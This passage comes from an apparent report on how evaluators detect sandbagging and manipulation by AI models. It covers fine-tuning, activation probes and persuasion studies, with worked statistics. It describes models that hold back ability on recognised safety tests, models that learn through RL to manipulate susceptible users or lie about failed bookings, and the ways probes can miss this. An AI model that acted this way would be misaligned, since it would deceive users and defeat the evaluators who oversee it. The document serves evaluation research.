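One natural case would make the dispute much easier to resolve. Suppose a developer tests a model for hacking ability and it scores 30%. Months later, the developer finds that customers have been getting it to solve equally hard tasks 70% of the time, with prompts and tools no better than the evaluators had. The developer would then know the full score without anyone having installed a password, and would still have the original weights.

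Researchers could then train a copy on the task. If its score rose to about 70%, the results from model organisms would have held in at least one real case. If it stayed near 30% after several hundred good examples, fine-tuning would have failed on the kind of model it is meant for. The customers' transcripts would also give internals-based auditors the honest reference they normally lack, so they could test whether grafting works on sandbagging that nobody designed.

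Researchers would have to rule out mundane explanations for such a case, such as customers sharing hints or choosing easier tasks, and would want to know whether the model recognised the original test as a test. Readouts like Anthropic's could help with that question even before a natural case is found. An evaluator could ask a model the same question many times, sort the attempts by whether the activations suggest awareness of a test, and compare the success rates. If the model regularly did worse on a dangerous question when its activations suggested awareness of a test, but not on a harmless question of similar difficulty, that would be the strongest evidence so far of sandbagging that nobody trained or prompted.

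Waiting for deployed models to show abilities that fine-tuning missed is a slower way to learn how often it fails. If developers fine-tuned 20 models before release and none later outdid its trained score, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, since at that rate 20 models would show no failures about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). That record would also cover only abilities that models eventually show to someone, so a model that hid an ability from both its evaluators and its customers would count as a success.

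## What each method can show about manipulation

Most of the tests described so far check a model's output against a fixed standard, such as the correct answer to a multiple-choice question or a set of tests that a program must pass. Manipulation has no such standard, because a model succeeds at it only by changing what a person believes or does.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence meant to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons, is open about its aim, and lets the person think it over. Manipulation bypasses the person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, or deliberately causing a false belief, is one form of manipulation.

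A model can therefore manipulate someone without saying anything false. Suppose a chatbot is selling a heart supplement to a man whose father died young of a heart attack, and it brings up the death whenever he hesitates. Heart disease runs in families, so everything it says might be true, but the chatbot is using his fear to stop him from thinking about whether the supplement works.

An evaluator has to measure both how the model tries to influence people and whether it succeeds, because manipulation can fail and an honest argument can change many minds. A large change in opinion is evidence that the model can persuade, but someone still has to examine the conversations to judge whether it manipulated anyone.

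Measuring the change takes many people, because they react so differently. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 15.7 × σ² / d²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of their ratings. If σ is 20 points and the difference is 2, that comes to 1,570 people per group.

Good training examples are also hard to find, since an argument that convinces one person may annoy another. Researchers can't ethically seriously harm participants, so they study small decisions and have to guess how far the results apply to large ones.

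### Training models to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a particular position, and then rated their agreement again. The persuasive effect, in points on this scale, is this group's average final rating minus that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

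The researchers tried two kinds of training. The first was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. For the second, they trained a version of GPT-4o as a reward model, using 56,283 conversations, to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the person saw the one the reward model rated highest.

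The table compares the average gains from training with those from other changes.

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Reward model, with open Llama models | 2.32 |
| Reward model, with commercial models | 0.63 |
| SFT on persuasive conversations | 0.26 (could be chance) |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.50 |
| Prompt asking for facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
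| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.59 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |

With the reward model, the effect of a small Llama model rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. That increase of about half is close to the 51% reported in the study's abstract as the largest gain from training after the initial stage. On the open models, the best prompt raised the effect about as much as the reward model did, and it needed no training data.

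The format of the test also made a large difference. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. An evaluator who tested only single messages would therefore underestimate how persuasive both models are.

### The cost in accuracy

The changes that made models more persuasive usually led them to make more factual claims, a smaller share of which were accurate. Using the reward model with the Llama models lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. The newer GPT-4o's accuracy was 12.5 points lower than the older one's. Asking the newer GPT-4o for facts and evidence lowered its accuracy to 62%, from 78% with other prompts. SFT on persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points but hardly affected persuasion.

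Another AI model did most of the fact-checking. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers, so the general pattern is probably sound.

The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told their largest Llama model to make things up, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but the model was no more persuasive. An accuracy check can show that a model is misinforming people, but it is a poor substitute for measuring how much the model influences them.

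### Whether this training reveals or teaches

The reward model didn't change the persuading model's weights. It only chose among replies that the model had written itself, so the ability to write them was already there. If the reward model's predictions have a correlation of r with the true effects of the replies, and those effects have a standard deviation of σ, the expected gain from choosing among 12 replies is roughly

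gain = 1.63 × r × σ

For example, if r is 0.3 and σ is 1 point, each choice gains about half a point. If the model's replies are more alike and σ is only 0.5, the gain halves. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this as a reason their method had less effect on commercial models, whose replies may vary less.

The reward model also supplied knowledge of what persuades British adults, which the persuading model may not have had. To get that knowledge, someone with only the original model would have to collect tens of thousands of conversations or find another way to predict people's reactions. The higher score therefore measures what the two models can do together, and only part of the improvement is evidence of an ability the persuading model already had.

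SFT could have failed even if the models were capable of more than they showed. It trained them to imitate other models' conversations, which limited how much they could improve. Some of those conversations may also have succeeded because the person was easy to persuade, in which case copying them would teach the models little about persuading anyone else.

None of these experiments tested whether training can restore persuasive ability that a model is hiding. Researchers could test this by password-locking a model's persuasive ability and measuring how much of it training restores.

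### What current models can do with a prompt

Current models can be very persuasive without special training. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people in 18,978 conversations. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were prompted to persuade by providing information. In the first two experiments, they changed opinions by an average of 13.9 points, compared with 4.7 for random members of the public and 8.3 for elite competitive debaters. In a later experiment, professional canvassers changed opinions by 6.9 points.

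By these comparisons, a leading model that persuades no better than a random member of the public is now doing unusually badly, and the evaluator should find out why before recording its ability as low.

The explanation may simply be a word limit. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. It made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. An evaluator who used such a limit would miss part of the model's ability even if the model performed as well as the limit allowed.

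In another experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. A change in donations is better evidence of influence on behaviour than a change in ratings, although little money was at stake.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they could no longer detect any effect on a new decision about donating.

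Participants were also poor judges of whether the AI was misleading them. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the AI had lied or made things up. Evaluators therefore can't rely on participants to report false claims, and participants might be even worse at noticing manipulation that uses true claims.

### When training produces manipulation

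Training a model to influence people can also change how it tends to treat them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used RL to train models to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). Their main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, almost always behaved acceptably at first. After a few rounds of training, it encouraged simulated therapy clients to follow harmful impulses and told customers that failed bookings had gone through.

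The harmful behaviour could also be selective. In one version of the therapy experiment, only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful advice. The model learned to recognise these users from their background and gave them harmful advice, but behaved properly with everyone else.

An average over all users can easily hide a large effect on a few people. If a model shifts the opinions of 2% of people by 30 points and has no effect on anyone else, the average shift is 0.6 points. By the formula above, an evaluator would need about 17,400 people per group to have a good chance of detecting it. The effect is much easier to detect by testing susceptible people separately, if the evaluator knows who they are.

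Standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, often showed no change after the training. Mixing in ordinary safety training improved scores on these tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. In the booking task, the researchers had another model filter out harmful conversations. The trained model then stopped lying about bookings and began to discourage people from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go in such bad weather.

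All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed some to reward bad advice, so the experiments don't show how often this would happen with real people. They do show that an evaluator can't judge a model's original inclinations from a copy trained to influence people, because the training may have caused the copy's manipulation.

### Google DeepMind's test of harmful manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They controlled the model's behaviour through its system prompt and describe no fine-tuning. One group of participants talked to a model with a hidden aim and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques. A second group talked to a model that had the same kind of aim but no instructions to manipulate, and that was instructed not to deceive. A third group read cards that favoured one side.

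The researchers measured beliefs on a scale from 0 to 100 and then gave participants a chance to act on them:

- In public policy, participants could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus.
- In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake part of a bonus on their choice or ask to see an adviser.
- In health, they chose between two fictional supplements and could ask to see an adviser or give up part of a bonus for a trial supply.

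The AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where it sometimes did worse than the cards. Results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries. A low score on one subject or in one country is therefore weak evidence about how the model would do elsewhere.

Another AI model checked the tested model's replies in the public policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and a false sense of urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the prompt asked for them and 8.8% when it didn't. But the two versions of the model didn't differ significantly in their effects on people's public policy beliefs or behaviour.

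Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs. This doesn't prove that the appeals backfire, because the model may have used them more often on people who were already resisting.

The 8.8% figure is also a limited guide to the model's own inclinations. It shows how the model pursued a hidden aim the researchers had given it, so it doesn't show whether the model would try to manipulate someone without such an aim.

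Google DeepMind (2026) says in a post about the study that it bases its testing for harmful manipulation on these evaluations. Testing with prompts is reasonable if the worry is what customers can make a model do. It offers less protection against a model that underperforms on purpose, and Google's newer models may be better at recognising tests. Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that this newer model is much more aware of evaluations.

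### Reading persuasion from activations

Probes can track persuasion during a conversation. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, as it processed conversations. One probe estimated whether the persuasion was succeeding. Others estimated the listener's personality and whether the persuader was appealing to logic, emotion or credibility.

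In conversations where one person asked another to donate to a charity, the first probe was most accurate around the middle, when people usually said whether they would give. In conversations written by AI models, it was most accurate near the end, where the decision usually came. So the probe seems to have picked up on speakers stating their decisions, which an auditor could also find by reading the text. In one conversation, its score fell when the person refused and rose again when the speakers exchanged friendly goodbyes.

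Disagreement over labels also limits the probe for persuasion strategies. When GPT-4 and a person labelled the strategies in the charity conversations, their agreement was only 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe can't be much more reliable than the labels an auditor uses to train or check it.

The model that Jaipersaud and colleagues probed was reading conversations that other models or people had written, so the probes don't show what was happening inside the persuader. They could still help an auditor search a large collection of transcripts with little compute.

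A deception probe can examine the persuader itself, but it is trained on examples of honest and deceptive statements. If the supplement-selling chatbot keeps mentioning the father's death and represents every statement as true, the probe may flag nothing. In the booking experiment, the probe might detect a model lying about a booking but miss a model using bad weather to discourage a customer. It may also miss false claims that the model believes.

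An auditor could ask the model whether it is trying to influence the user, then run the probe on its answer. If the model denies it while representing the denial as false, the probe might catch the lie, as it did with several models that denied their hidden goals. But some models might not represent what they are doing as manipulation. In the therapy experiment, the model's written reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

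Looking inside the model for a feature associated with manipulation avoids the reliance on lies, but an active feature shows only that the model is using the concept. The model could be planning to manipulate someone, writing a novel about a con artist, or warning a user about a scam, and an auditor needs more evidence to tell which. Even if the model is planning to manipulate the user, the activations can't show whether the user will fall for it.

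To test whether the feature changes the model's effect on people, researchers could suppress it and randomly assign participants to talk to the ordinary model or the edited one. Suppose the ordinary model shifts opinions by 9 points and the edited one by 5. By the earlier formula, about 400 people per group would be enough to detect that difference. They would also need to test a random edit of the same strength, since almost any edit might make the replies worse. If only the edit to the feature reduced persuasion, they would have good evidence that the feature contributes to it. They would still need to read the conversations to see whether the persuasion was manipulative.

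### A worked audit

Suppose an evaluator tests a new model for persuasion, with 1,600 people in each group. The model shifts opinions by 3 points compared with a control group. The evaluator trains a copy of the model on persuasive conversations, and the copy shifts opinions by 9 points. A deception probe also flags one of the original model's conversations. The table shows which conclusions each result supports.

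| Result | Ability | Concealment | Inclination |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original shifts opinions by 3 points | It can persuade people at least this much | None: a poor prompt, a word limit or refusals could explain the low score | None, because the evaluator told it to persuade |
| The trained copy shifts them by 9 points | People who can repeat the training can get about this much | Weak evidence, because training also improves honest models | None about the original |
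| The probe flags the original | None | Depends on which statement it flagged | Weak evidence that the model will lie when told to persuade |

The evaluator then gives the same training to a similar model that isn't hiding anything. Its effect rises by 5 points, compared with 6 for the suspected model. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error is about 1.4 points for each gain and about 2 points for the difference between them. The 1-point difference could easily be chance, so the training provides no good evidence of concealment.

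Changing how the evaluator describes the test could provide better evidence. Suppose the original model shifts opinions by 3 points when the evaluator describes the task as a safety test and by 9 points when the evaluator describes it as debating practice, with the same topics and instructions. The model then had the ability before any training, and it held back in what it took to be a safety test. The evaluator should read the conversations before calling this sandbagging. If the model openly declined to argue for one side, it was refusing. If it appeared to try but used weak arguments, sandbagging becomes a more likely explanation.

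The probe's flag needs similar care. Suppose that in earlier tests it flagged 60% of conversations in which a model lied and 20% of those in which an honest model argued for a position it had received. If the evaluator thought there was a 10% chance that the model lied in this conversation, the flag raises it to 25%:

(1/9) × (60/20) = 1/3, or odds of 1 to 3

It also matters which sentence triggered the probe. If the model was quoting a statistic about public policy, it may have been lying to the participant, which has little to do with hiding an ability. If it was claiming to be bad at persuasion, the probe's result is a reason to suspect that it can persuade better than it claims.

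None of this shows whether the model would manipulate people by default. To find out, the evaluator has to study the original model in ordinary conversations, without telling it to persuade, and include people who are easy to influence. If only 20 of 1,000 simulated users are susceptible and the evaluator finds no manipulation, the model could still manipulate up to about 14% of susceptible users. With 500 susceptible users, the limit falls to about 0.6%. These limits assume that the evaluator can recognise manipulation and that the model doesn't manipulate simulated users less than real ones.
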